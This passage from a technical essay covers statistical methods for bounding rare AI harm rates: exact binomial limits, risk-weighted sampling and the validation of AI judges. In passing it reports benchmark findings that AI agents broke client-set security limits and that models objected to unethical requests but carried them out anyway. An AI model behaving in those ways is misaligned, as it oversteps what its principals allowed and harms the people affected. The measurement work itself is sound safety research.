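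Feng and colleagues come closest to simulating a low failure rate, using a rate of 1% with 10,000 judge labels and 1,000 runs. However, their test certifies models with failure rates below 25%, so a model that fails 1% of the time should pass, and this setting shows only how often the test rejects a safe model. The test can wrongly certify a model only when the true rate is 25% or more, and in those simulations it kept the error rate at about the intended 5%. The simulated evidence that the test limits wrong certifications therefore comes from failure rates at least 2,500 times the one in the example.

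### Why normal approximations fail

All three studies build their intervals or tests from a normal approximation, which treats the error in an estimate as following a bell curve. This works well when there are many events on each side of the count, but the number of harms in 2,000 random conversations is nearly always zero or one. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, use a classical theorem to limit how wrong the approximation can be. Even if the variance is known, the guaranteed limit on the error in coverage is about

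0.47 ÷ √(expected number of events)

With 30 expected harms, the limit on the error is 9 percentage points. With 0.2 expected harms, the limit exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The actual error can be much smaller than the limit, but a developer can't rely on that.

Bai and Lam point out that waiting until the sample contains 30 harms is circular, because inferring from 30 observed harms that about 30 were expected already relies on an approximation of this kind. A developer who keeps reading until the thirtieth harm also needs a different interval, since the number of reviews is random. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, reaching 30 harms would take about 300,000 reviews on average.

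The most dangerous failure occurs when the experts find no harm. The usual standard error for a proportion, √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ n), is then zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. PPI++ has the same problem. With no harmful labels, the data show no relationship between the judge's flags and the experts' decisions, so the estimated weight is zero, which makes the estimate and its standard error zero too. A developer who followed the steps that Feng and colleagues give for a PPI++ test would certify the model at any threshold above zero, even one in a billion.

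Suppose the developer wanted to show that the harm rate was below 1 in 20,000 when it was really 1 in 10,000. The PPI++ test would wrongly certify the model about 82% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The published simulation couldn't have revealed this because its failure rate was 25%, and at that rate the chance that 100 expert labels contain no failures is less than one in a trillion.

Chen and colleagues' intervals use a logarithmic scale to improve coverage near 0% and 100%, but that scale is undefined at a rate of exactly zero, so their formula gives no interval there. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that normal approximations "may lose precision" for rare failures and suggest exact limits instead. Their proof has the same limitation. It puts the chance of wrongly certifying a model at 5% plus error terms, one of which shrinks with the square root of the number of harmful labels.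 With one harmful label or none, that term could be large.

Ordinary prediction-powered inference does better in the example, partly by luck. The judge's false flags usually keep the standard error well above zero, and the one-sided 95% upper limit falls below the true rate only about 1% of the time. A better judge would make that limit less reliable. If the judge raised no false flags and still caught 80% of harms, 96% of labelled samples would contain none of its mistakes. The method would then make no correction for the harms the judge missed, and its upper limit would be too low about two-thirds of the time.

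Some evidence of the problem also comes from outside these calculations. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, choose which items to label as they go and report roughly the right coverage on most of their eight datasets. On one, ULB, coverage was far too low, which they link to rare events and limited labels. They also found that their original formula sometimes underestimated the variance, so they added a correction that widens intervals when labels are few. Such a correction multiplies the errors seen in the sample, so it can't supply the missing uncertainty when the sample contains none.

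### What exact limits do instead

Exact limits replace the bell curve with the binomial distribution, which gives the true probability of every possible count. The zero-event bound is the simplest case. The calculation rules out every harm rate at which as few harms as were observed would turn up less than 5% of the time, a method statisticians call inverting a test.

The limit is valid for any sample size and any harm rate, provided the sample is random and the experts are right. It is usually a little too high because counts are whole numbers, so the chance of error can seldom be exactly 5%. Bai and Lam conclude that the exact interval is conservative but safe, while the normal and Wilson intervals are narrower and sometimes contain the true rate less often than stated.

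The next table gives one-sided 95% upper limits for a typical labelled sample of 2,000 random conversations with no harms and two false flags. The last column shows how often each limit would fall below the true rate over repeated samples.

| Method | Upper limit, per 10,000 | Limit below the true rate of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert count, normal approximation | 0 | 82% of samples |
| PPI++ | 0 | about 82% |
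| Prediction-powered inference | 12.4 | about 1% |
| Corrected rate, with sensitivity from 100 known harms | 15.6 | about 1% |
| Expert count, exact limit | 15.0 | never |

The exact limit is slightly lower than the corrected rate's limit and only a fifth higher than the prediction-powered limit, even though it uses none of the judge's million labels. Reading the 1,080 cases the judge flagged takes about half as many reviews and, with a representative set of known harms, gives an upper limit of 1.3.

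## Sampling more heavily where harm is likelier

Experts who sample unflagged conversations at random spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. Many judges give each conversation a risk score, and one that scores just below the flagging threshold is more likely to be harmful than one that scores near zero. The developer can sample high-scoring conversations at a higher rate for expert review, provided it knows every conversation's chance of selection. Dividing reviews between flagged and unflagged conversations is the crudest version of this method.

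### Weighting by the inverse of the selection chance

Suppose the experts have already read all 1,080 flags. The judge missed 20 harms among the other 998,920 conversations, and 15 of those are among the 20,000 with the highest scores. The experts have time for 30,000 more reviews and divide them as follows.

| Score | Conversations | Missed harms | Reviews | Chance of selection | Weight | Harms expected in the sample |
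|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 20,000 | 15 | 6,000 | 30% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Lower | 978,920 | 5 | 24,000 | 2.45% | 41 | 0.12 |

Dividing the 4.6 expected harms by 30,000 reviews would give 1.5 per 10,000, nearly eight times the true missed-harm rate of 0.2. To remove this bias, the developer counts each harm as one divided by its chance of selection:

estimated number of missed harms = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over the harms found

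A harm from the higher-score group counts as 3.3 harms and one from the lower-score group as 41. On average, the first group contributes 15 and the second 5, which add up to the correct total of 20. Bad scores make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, because the weights depend only on selection chances that the developer set.

The standard error is about 15 harms, compared with 25 for a plain random sample of the same size. A plain sample would need about 79,000 reviews to reach the same standard error of about 15.

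*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube used this method to measure how many videos broke its rules. A version of the method more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and narrowed the intervals by over 30%. The best chance of selecting an item is proportional to the square root of its estimated risk. In the example, harm is 147 times as common in the higher-score group, so the experts are about 12 times as likely to read a conversation from that group.

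Every conversation needs some chance of being sampled. Liu points out that if past samples contained no violations in some range of scores, a simple calculation puts the risk there at zero, and the square-root rule then never samples that range again. Weighting can't correct for this, because later samples contain no conversations from that range. The usual remedy is to draw a fixed share of the sample at random from all traffic.

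### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has used score-based sampling every day for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues measure prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to posts violating a policy, so a widely seen post counts for more than an obscure one. Each post has a number of views C and a risk score s from Pinterest's safety models. Its sampling weight is

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

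The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and scores affect the chance of selection. The small constant ε keeps that chance above zero. Posts without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. In production, ν and γ are both 1.

On each draw, a post's chance p of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all posts. If Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

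prevalence = sum of (C × Y ÷ p) ÷ sum of (C ÷ p)

with both sums taken over the sampled posts. With Pinterest's settings, the views cancel out and each sampled post counts in proportion to 1 ÷ (s + ε). A violation with a score of 0.01 therefore counts about 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9.

Pinterest labels the sampled posts with a language model that can also read images. The model uses a policy description that experts have reviewed, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level for each post. Before Pinterest launches a metric, the model's results must agree, within a set tolerance, with the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people keep checking a random part of the sample. Labeling with the model costs about 95% less than with human reviewers.

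Dobi and colleagues give 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 labels as typical daily budgets, which are enough to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence. In the three policy areas they report, violations were 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as common in samples drawn using the scores as in samples drawn by views alone. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures confidential, so the number of violations in a sample is unknown. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 with an elevenfold increase would contain about 11 violations.

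### When the weights become too uneven

A few very large weights can dominate an estimate. Survey statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

If 100 items all have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 100. Raising one of those weights to 41 reduces the effective sample size to 11.

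Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 posts, about 0.5% of them violations, and repeatedly drew samples of 10,000 to label. Raising the score exponent γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the intervals about 46% narrower. An exponent of 2 narrowed them by roughly another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the labels. With an exponent of 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the intervals were 2.9 times as wide as with an exponent of 1, and the effective sample size was about 1% of the labels, or roughly 100. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest exponent that yields enough violations.

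They also made the scores worse at separating violations from other posts, as might happen when a safety model goes out of date. The intervals became 27% wider with moderate degradation and 63% wider with severe degradation, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence. The effective sample size did not reflect this loss of precision. It rose slightly, from 43% to 49% of the labels, while the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. Pinterest therefore also monitors the number of violations.

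The simulated prevalence is about 50 times the harm rate in the running example. With an exponent of 1, each simulated sample contained about 190 violations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the same relative gain would produce about four violations per sample, too few for the normal approximation behind Pinterest's published intervals.

All of this depends on knowing the selection chances. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta where the team had to estimate them. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 accounts on a messaging platform, taken from a queue that over-represented flagged accounts, and judged 31.9% to be scams. Weighting the sample to resemble all accounts reduced that to 3.0%, but the weights were so uneven that the effective sample size failed the team's check. (Meta altered the published figures slightly for confidentiality.) Darmon and colleagues call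 3.0% the best available estimate rather than the truth. A developer whose only expert labels come from user complaints and old flags would have the same problem.

A developer can make the weights vary less by fixing in advance how many reviews each group of outputs gets. In Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's version, called stratified importance sampling, they divide the data into groups, give each group reviews in proportion to its size, and use the scores only to choose items within a group. Under this method, about 29,400 of the 30,000 reviews in the worked example would go to lower-score conversations.

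They tested this on six datasets by comparing its mean squared error with that of plain random sampling. The rarest target was a classifier's mistakes in a proprietary dataset, which occurred in 0.44% of cases. With 500 labels, combining scores and groups was 6.3 times as efficient as random sampling, compared with 4.2 times for scores alone and 2.6 times for groups alone. On a breast cancer dataset, using scores alone was slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination was 1.65 times as efficient. Scores alone did better than the combination on a set of handwritten digits with 80 labels, and on the proprietary dataset with 2,500 labels. The tests measured the error of the estimates, so they don't show whether an upper bound would hold.

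### Errors in the labels

Drawing more violations into the sample doesn't protect the estimate from false positives. The weights undo the effect of the scores, so on average the estimate matches what the labeller would have reported after labelling every post, including its false positives. A false positive on a low-score post also gets that post's large weight.

Dobi and colleagues calculate that when prevalence is 0.1% and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false positives. Pinterest still normally reports the uncorrected prevalence.

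As a rule of thumb, the company applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between AI and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric should detect. The first threshold corresponds to a precision of about 90%. The judge in the running example has a precision of only 7.4%, so the correction would apply under this rule.

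The correction depends mostly on the false-positive rate, so Pinterest sets the size of its validation samples by the number of harmless posts. It draws these samples with the same known selection probabilities as the main sample. If the labeller made more mistakes on popular posts, a test on typical posts would understate the share of views affected by those mistakes, and the correction would subtract too little.

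Dobi and colleagues also compared the decisions of AI and human labellers with those of policy experts. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, from a single trained non-expert reviewer for two policy areas, A and B.

| Labeller | Sensitivity, A | False-positive rate, A | Sensitivity, B | False-positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
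| Majority of three AI labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |

Three AI labels together came fairly close to one human reviewer, though individual models differed widely. Newer models may do better. But for the false-positive rate to fall by 2.7 points, the single reviewer must have wrongly marked at least 2.7% of the harmless posts in area A, which is 27 times the 0.1% in the running example. Ordinary posts may be easier, but matching a human reviewer on this test is not evidence of a false-positive rate near 0.1%.

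### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

A developer with access to a model's internals can sample from a version that gives harmful replies more often, then correct the count. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* does this one prompt at a time. Its method alters the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, samples replies from that version, and weights each harmful reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's probability. If the unsafe version is 200 times as likely to write a certain harmful reply, that reply gets a weight of 1/200. Mixing in some of the original model's behaviour keeps the two versions similar enough for the weights to be usable.

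With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The main comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples for each of 313 harmful requests. It left out requests where none of those samples was harmful, so the evidence is weakest for the rarest harms.

These are probabilities for particular prompts, and they can change enormously with the wording. For one request to the model Phi-4, rephrasing raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. To estimate a harm rate for real traffic, a developer would need a random sample of real prompts and, for longer conversations, a way to simulate how users respond. The method also requires the model's weights and still relies on a fallible AI judge to decide which replies are harmful.

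The unsafe version may also fail in different ways from the original. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) found that weighted estimates could be far off when a coding failure took several forms and the altered model didn't reproduce all of them. The paper's alternative reverses the change that safety training made, then continues in the same direction, past the model as it was before that training, until failures are common. It then estimates how quickly failures become rarer as the model is moved back towards its safety-trained state, and extends that trend to where they are rare. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, some at rates near 1 in 100,000. That accuracy is impressive for about 1,000 labels, but the method depends on the trend continuing where nobody has measured it,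 so it doesn't give an upper bound.

Another approach is to choose the prompts most likely to cause failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems and learned which details caused mistakes. In one problem, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Concentrating on such versions reduced the number of model runs needed by a factor of up to 156. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure, which are the cases most like a very rare harm. Real conversations also have no short list of details to vary.

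### Low-score conversations and the upper bound

Risk scores improve an estimate much more than they improve an upper bound. In the worked example, they reduce the standard error by 40% but don't clearly improve the bound. The 24,000 lower-score reviews contain no harm about 88% of the time. The weighted estimate for that group is then zero, but the zero-event bound is still about 120 missed harms, or 1.2 per 10,000 conversations overall. An exact calculation that also accounts for the higher-score group gives a bound of about 1.3. A plain random sample of 30,000 gives 1.0 if it contains no harm, which happens 55% of the time, and 1.6 or more otherwise.

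Sampling high-score conversations even more heavily makes the bound worse. If the experts read all 20,000 higher-score conversations and only 10,000 lower-score ones, they would find all 15 harms in the higher-score group. But even if they found none in the lower-score sample, there could be about 290 more among the remaining lower-score conversations, so the bound would rise to 3.1 per 10,000.

The largest weight sets the limit. Let W be that weight, on a scale where every item in a plain random sample has a weight of 1. In the worst case, all the missed harm is among the conversations with weight W, and each draw is W times less likely to find it. If n reviews find no harm, the bound is

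3 × W ÷ n

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) states that ordinary binomial limits don't apply to weighted samples, and its upper bound on failure depends on the largest possible weight. Drawing a share λ of the sample at random from all traffic keeps the largest weight, W, at or below 1/λ, so the bound is at most 3 ÷ (λ × n). Liu suggests a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. With 30,000 clean reviews, the bound is then at most 10 per 10,000 for λ = 0.1 and 2 per 10,000 for λ = 0.5, the same as if the experts had read only the randomly drawn part.

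Better statistics can make the bound valid, but large weights can still make it slow to tighten. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses an AI score to choose which transactions auditors check, and its confidence intervals are valid however inaccurate the score is. For each possible error rate, the method runs an imaginary series of bets that should make no money on average if that rate is the true one. At 95% confidence, it rules out a rate once that rate's bets have multiplied the starting stake by 20. The guarantee covers every stage of the audit, so auditors can check the interval repeatedly without correcting for it, and stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. But each bet has to be small enough that even the largest possible weighted error can't lose more than the money left, so large weights make high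 error rates slower to rule out.

Normal approximations are especially unreliable here. In one of Liu's simulations, when a sample of 1,000 contained no violations from the low-risk group, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small. In a more realistic simulation, confidence intervals based on normal approximations performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000.

Suppose the lower-score group in the worked example contained 50 missed harms instead of 5. The 24,000 reviews would still find none of them 29% of the time. In those cases, the developer would typically estimate 15 missed harms, with a normal upper limit of about 25, when the true number was 65. Finding one would add 41 to the estimate.

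## What checks of AI judges against human labels can establish

A developer estimates a judge's sensitivity and specificity in a validation study, by comparing the judge's labels with human labels for the same sample of outputs. Four studies from 2026 describe such checks in unusual detail. Their evidence is good enough for rates of ten percent or more, but for a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, even the largest check would need to be more than 100 times larger.

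### Too few harmless outputs

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine AI models that can read images, mostly on politically sensitive subjects, and counted how often their replies favoured the Chinese government's official account. Claude Opus 4.7 judged all 21,708 replies and flagged 10.9%. GPT-5.5 also judged them, and three experts labelled a sample of 200.

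By majority vote, the experts found 41 of the 200 replies slanted. Claude caught 18 of these and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 159, while GPT-5.5 caught 19 and wrongly flagged 1. The false-positive rates are therefore 1.9% and 0.6%. (An appendix divides by all 200 replies, which gives Claude 1.5%, but a slanted reply can't be a false positive.)

Yang and colleagues conclude that false positives are negligible and that the true rate is at least 10.9%. Their labels support this. With three false positives in 159, the false-positive rate could be up to 4.8%, but at Claude's measured sensitivity it would have to be almost 7% before false flags outnumbered missed cases. Correcting for both kinds of error gives a rate of about 21%. The upper bound is much looser, because Claude's sensitivity could be as low as 31%, and dividing the flag rate by that gives 36%.

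The same amount of checking would be nearly useless for a rare harm. A judge that made no false alarms on 200 harmless conversations could still have a false-positive rate of 1.5%, which is 150 times a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. At those rates, a million conversations would include 100 harmful ones and produce about 15,000 false flags. In the study of slanted replies, an error of 1.5 percentage points in the false-positive rate would be tolerable, because it would move the corrected rate of 21% by about 3 points in either direction.

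To show that the false-positive rate is no higher than the harm rate, people would have to label 30,000 harmless conversations and find that the judge flagged none of them. Even that result wouldn't lower the upper bound on harm, because it wouldn't prove that any of the judge's flags were false.

### Judges that miss most of the harm

The food-ordering company's automated check marked none of 100 test conversations as failures, although reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. It did slightly better on recurring problems, catching two of the nine that reviewers had identified in one batch. Zhang and colleagues put its overall sensitivity at roughly 18%.

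The check had missed all 23 defects, so its clean result set no upper bound on the defect rate. Two catches out of nine put the lower limit on its sensitivity at 4.1%. No flags in 100 conversations means a flag rate of at most 3.0%, so the upper bound on the defect rate would be about 72%, before allowing for the uncertainty in both figures. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't give a useful bound either. With no flags, it subtracts the false-positive rate from zero, so the result is zero or negative whatever the specificity.

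Zhang and colleagues also calculate that if a check this weak flagged 10% of conversations, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed sensitivity and specificity. They offer this only as an order of magnitude, because nobody measured the specificity and because the sensitivity refers to recurring problems while the flag rate refers to conversations.

The language model noted a suspected bug in 125 of another 220 conversations, but its notes had no effect on the pass-or-fail result. Validating only the notes would have made the check look far better than it was. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) gives the general rule of validating the final labels used to calculate the published rate, since a pipeline can combine mostly correct decisions into a wrong label.

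### When one label stands for hundreds of outputs

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents that look for security flaws stay within the limits a client sets. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent could reach the goal only by breaking the rules, so every success proved a violation. Of 1,440 runs with stated limits, 227 succeeded. A judge read the other 1,213 and flagged 331.

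An expert who couldn't see the judge's verdicts then audited 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs, and found violations in 36 of the flagged runs and none of the unflagged ones. If every audited run counts equally, the judge cleared 50 of 64 harmless runs, a specificity of 78%. But flagged runs made up half of the audit and only 27% of the runs it represented. Weighting each group by its real size raises the specificity to 90.5%. On an earlier set of 100 runs labelled by five people, the same judge's specificity was 65.4%. For eight of its nine false positives in that set, one or two of the five people had also seen a violation.

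The audit's sensitivity of 100% needs similar care, because all 36 violations came from the flagged group and only the 50 unflagged runs it checked could reveal a miss. Finding none there still allows a missed-harm rate of up to 5.8%, or about 51 violations among the 882 unflagged runs, which would put the sensitivity as low as 82%. If the 36 violations had been a random sample of all violations, catching all of them would have implied a sensitivity of at least 92%.

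Caldwell and colleagues count every flag as a violation in their main results and give corrected figures only as a sensitivity analysis. This is sensible, because the correction already breaks down at a flag rate of about 9%. For the model Trinity Large Thinking, the judge flagged 16 of 172 unsuccessful runs, or 9.3%. The correction assumes a false-positive rate of 9.5%, so it produces a negative number, which is set to zero. The corrected figure therefore treats all 16 flags as false alarms and counts only the 8 proven violations.

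In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models unethical workplace requests and software tools for carrying them out. A judge sorted the 16,822 responses that made a substantive tool call into four groups, including the "say-do gap", in which the model objects but performs the harmful action anyway. One Portuguese-speaking author labelled 83 of the responses without knowing which model had written them.

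| Judge's label | Responses | Checked by the author | Responses each check stands for | Say-do gaps the author found | Added to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 14,500 | 24 | 604 | 2 | 7.2 points |
| Say-do gap | 1,440 | 21 | 69 | 14 | 5.7 points |
| Used the tool to report or warn | 685 | 25 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 197 | 13 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is 12.9%, with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 24.1%, compared with 8.6% from the judge alone. More than half of the weighted estimate comes from two disagreements between the judge and the human labels in the largest group. The estimate would have been 5.7% with no disagreements in that group and about 20% with four. The group received 29% of the labels but accounts for about 97% of the estimate's variance.

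The interval could also have been misleadingly narrow. If the true share in the largest group is 2 in 24, a sample of 24 would contain no say-do gap about one time in eight. Bonás and colleagues calculated their interval by repeatedly resampling their labels, and resampling 24 identical labels gives no variation. With no say-do gap in that sample, the interval would have run from roughly 4% to 7%, even though the true rate could still be another 10 points higher.

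In the running example, the unflagged conversations are the large group. If experts checked only 24 of them, each would represent about 42,000 conversations, and finding a single harm that the judge missed would add more than 400 per 10,000 to the estimated rate.

The next table shows how many unflagged outputs people checked in each study, and what the upper bound on the missed-harm rate would be if those outputs had been a random sample and none had been harmful.

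| Study | Unflagged outputs checked | Real cases among them | Bound if there had been none | Multiple of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 | 23 defects | 3.0% | 300 |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude as judge | 179 | 23 | 1.7% | 170 |
| Caldwell and colleagues | 50 | 0 | 5.8% | 580 |
| Bonás and colleagues | 38 | 2 | 7.6% | 760 |

### Enriched validation sets

Developers add harmful or difficult cases to validation sets because random samples contain too few of them. Medical researchers do the same. In an abstract for the 2016 conference *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues describe a study of hearing tests for children starting school. Hearing loss was so rare that they had to recruit children with and without it separately. They warn that this design can cause spectrum bias, meaning that a test performs differently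 on the people in the study than on those it is meant for.

The effect can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites an analysis of scans for ruptured breast implants, in which measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients who had symptoms. Specificity can change as well as sensitivity. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) found that the accuracy of cervical smear tests in 1,781 women varied with age and with where the study took place.

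AI classifiers vary in the same way. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), one version of a classifier made no false alarms on sets of maths and coding prompts but wrongly flagged 5.3% of a set of general instructions. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives average false-alarm rates of 0.01% and 0.04% for replies to maths, coding and general-knowledge questions. Rates that low would be useful for rare harms, but replies to such questions are among the easiest for a judge to classify.

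Suppose a judge wrongly flags 9% of borderline conversations and 0.01% of ordinary ones, and that 1% of harmless traffic is borderline. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.1%, as in the running example. The measured rate would be 4.5% on a validation set that is half borderline and 0.01% on a set with no borderline cases. If the borderline share of harmless traffic later rose from 1% to 1.1%, the judge would raise 90 more false flags per million conversations, even though neither the judge nor the harm rate had changed.

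If the harmless examples used to estimate the false-alarm rate include too many difficult cases, the upper bound on harm can be too low. Too many easy cases only make the bound looser. A set of blatant harms also lowers the bound, because it makes the judge look more sensitive than it is. Pinterest avoids both problems by drawing its validation posts from the content it measures.

An apparent false alarm may be a real problem. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tried to induce a particular false claim in AI answers, and counted a flag as a false positive if the answer avoided that claim. People reviewed 25 of these flags and confirmed none as a false alarm. In 22 cases the answer contained another genuine error, 2 were labelling mistakes, and 1 was unclear. A developer who subtracted such flags as proven false alarms would undercount real harm.

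### Accuracy, agreement and kappa

Validation studies often report a single figure, such as accuracy, the share of outputs that the judge labels correctly. Accuracy depends on how many of the test outputs are harmful. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports 96% agreement between its judging system and human labels on one test set, but a weighted accuracy of 72% on a second set with more fabricated citations. In the running example, the judge's accuracy is 99.90%, which is lower than the 99.99% that a judge would score if it never flagged anything.

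Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between the judge and human labels, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge in the running example has a kappa of 0.80 on a test set that is half harmful and 0.14 on real traffic, although its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. On the half-harmful set, a judge with ten times the false-positive rate would also score 0.80 if it caught 81% of harms instead of 80%.

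Human annotators can also agree on most conversations and still miss many defects. Two annotators who independently read 80 of the food-ordering conversations agreed on 90% of them, with a kappa of 0.61. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a genuine defect.

Likewise, a judge with a low kappa can still be useful. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), the judge's kappa with two reviewers on whether a request involved harm was about 0.5, because it applied the "harm" label too often. But whenever it labeled a request "no harm", the reviewers' consensus was the same. This agreement matters more for an upper bound because it concerns missed harm, though the strength of the evidence depends on how many "no harm" labels the reviewers checked.

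*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. This suits the paper's purpose of comparing models whose violations are fairly common (its simulations use rates from 1% to 50%). But balanced accuracy ranks judges exactly as Youden's J does, so it has the same weakness when harms are rare. In one of the paper's examples, Judge A catches 25% of violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless outputs, while Judge B catches 20% and wrongly flags none of 800 harmless outputs. Balanced accuracy favours A, by 0.61 to 0.60, yet at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, A would raise about 1,000 false flags for every true one.

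### What a validation report must state

To support an upper bound on a rare harm, a validation report needs to give:

- the written definition of harm, the unit, and the final label that the developer counts;
- how the developer chose the outputs for checking, including each one's chance of selection;
- the number of true flags, false flags, missed harms and correctly cleared outputs in each group, before any weighting;
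- where the known harms came from, and the judge's results for each kind of harm. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) acknowledges that its 200 human labels are generally too few for reliable figures by category;
- how many unflagged outputs people read, and how many harms they found there;
- how many apparent false alarms a second reviewer confirmed, if the bound subtracts them;
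- who did the labelling, whether they could see the judge's verdict, and how often they missed known harms.

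## A disputed antibody survey with the same problem

The best-documented public dispute about specificity at low rates concerns a survey of COVID-19 antibodies, which the immune system makes in response to infection. In April 2020, a team based mostly at Stanford University tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, to estimate how many people there had already caught the virus, and 50 tests came back positive. A positive test corresponds to a judge's flag, and the prevalence, or share of people who had caught the virus, corresponds to the harm rate. Over the next year and a half, the team, its critics and several groups of statisticians analysed nearly the same counts by different methods. Their lower limits on the prevalence differed far more than most of their upper limits.

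### The first announcement

Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, recruited volunteers through Facebook advertisements and tested them at drive-through sites. The positive rate was 1.5%, which rose to 2.8% when the team weighted the results to match the county by sex, ethnicity and postcode. After correcting for test errors under three sets of assumptions, the team estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents, or 48,000 to 81,000 people, had caught the virus. The county had confirmed only 956 cases, so infections seemed to be 50 to 85 times as common as confirmed cases. That made the disease look much less deadly than other estimates suggested.

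The evidence on false positives was limited. The manufacturer had run the test on 371 blood samples from before the pandemic and reported two positives. The team ran it on 30 more and found none. Two false positives in 401 give a specificity of 99.5%, with a 95% interval from 98.3% to 99.9%.

At a specificity of 99.5%, a survey of 3,330 uninfected people would produce about 17 false positives. Bennett and Steyvers (2020), in *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, repeated the calculation with 98.1%, the lowest plausible specificity they took from the preprint, and got 63. That is more than all the positives in the survey, so the result was possible even if nobody in the county had caught the virus. The 98.1% is the lower limit from the manufacturer's samples alone. Including the team's 30 samples raises the limit to 98.3%, which still gives 57 false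 positives.

This calculation shows that the validation data couldn't rule out that all 50 positives were false, not that they were. A false-positive rate of 1.5% would explain all 50, and a test with that rate would produce two or fewer false positives in 401 samples about 6% of the time.

The team's original interval, based on all 401 samples, was also too narrow, running from 2.0% to 3.5%. Raising the specificity from 98.3% to 99.9%, with everything else fixed, moves the corrected rate from 1.4% to 3.4%. Uncertainty about specificity alone should therefore have produced a wider interval than the one the team published for all its uncertainties together. The preprint did warn that a specificity below 97.9% would bring the estimate under 1% and the lower limit to zero, but that threshold applies to the weighted rate of 2.8%. For the unweighted rate, a specificity of 98.5% is already low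 enough for false positives to account for every positive result.

### The revised estimate

Within two weeks, Bendavid and colleagues had collected 13 validation samples. Of 3,324 specimens from people presumed uninfected, 16 tested positive. The specificity was again 99.5%, but its interval had narrowed to between 99.2% and 99.7%. They also replaced their original error formula with a bootstrap, which resamples the data thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. The unweighted prevalence was now 1.2% (interval 0.7% to 1.8%), and the weighted prevalence was 2.8% (interval 1.3% to 4.7%).

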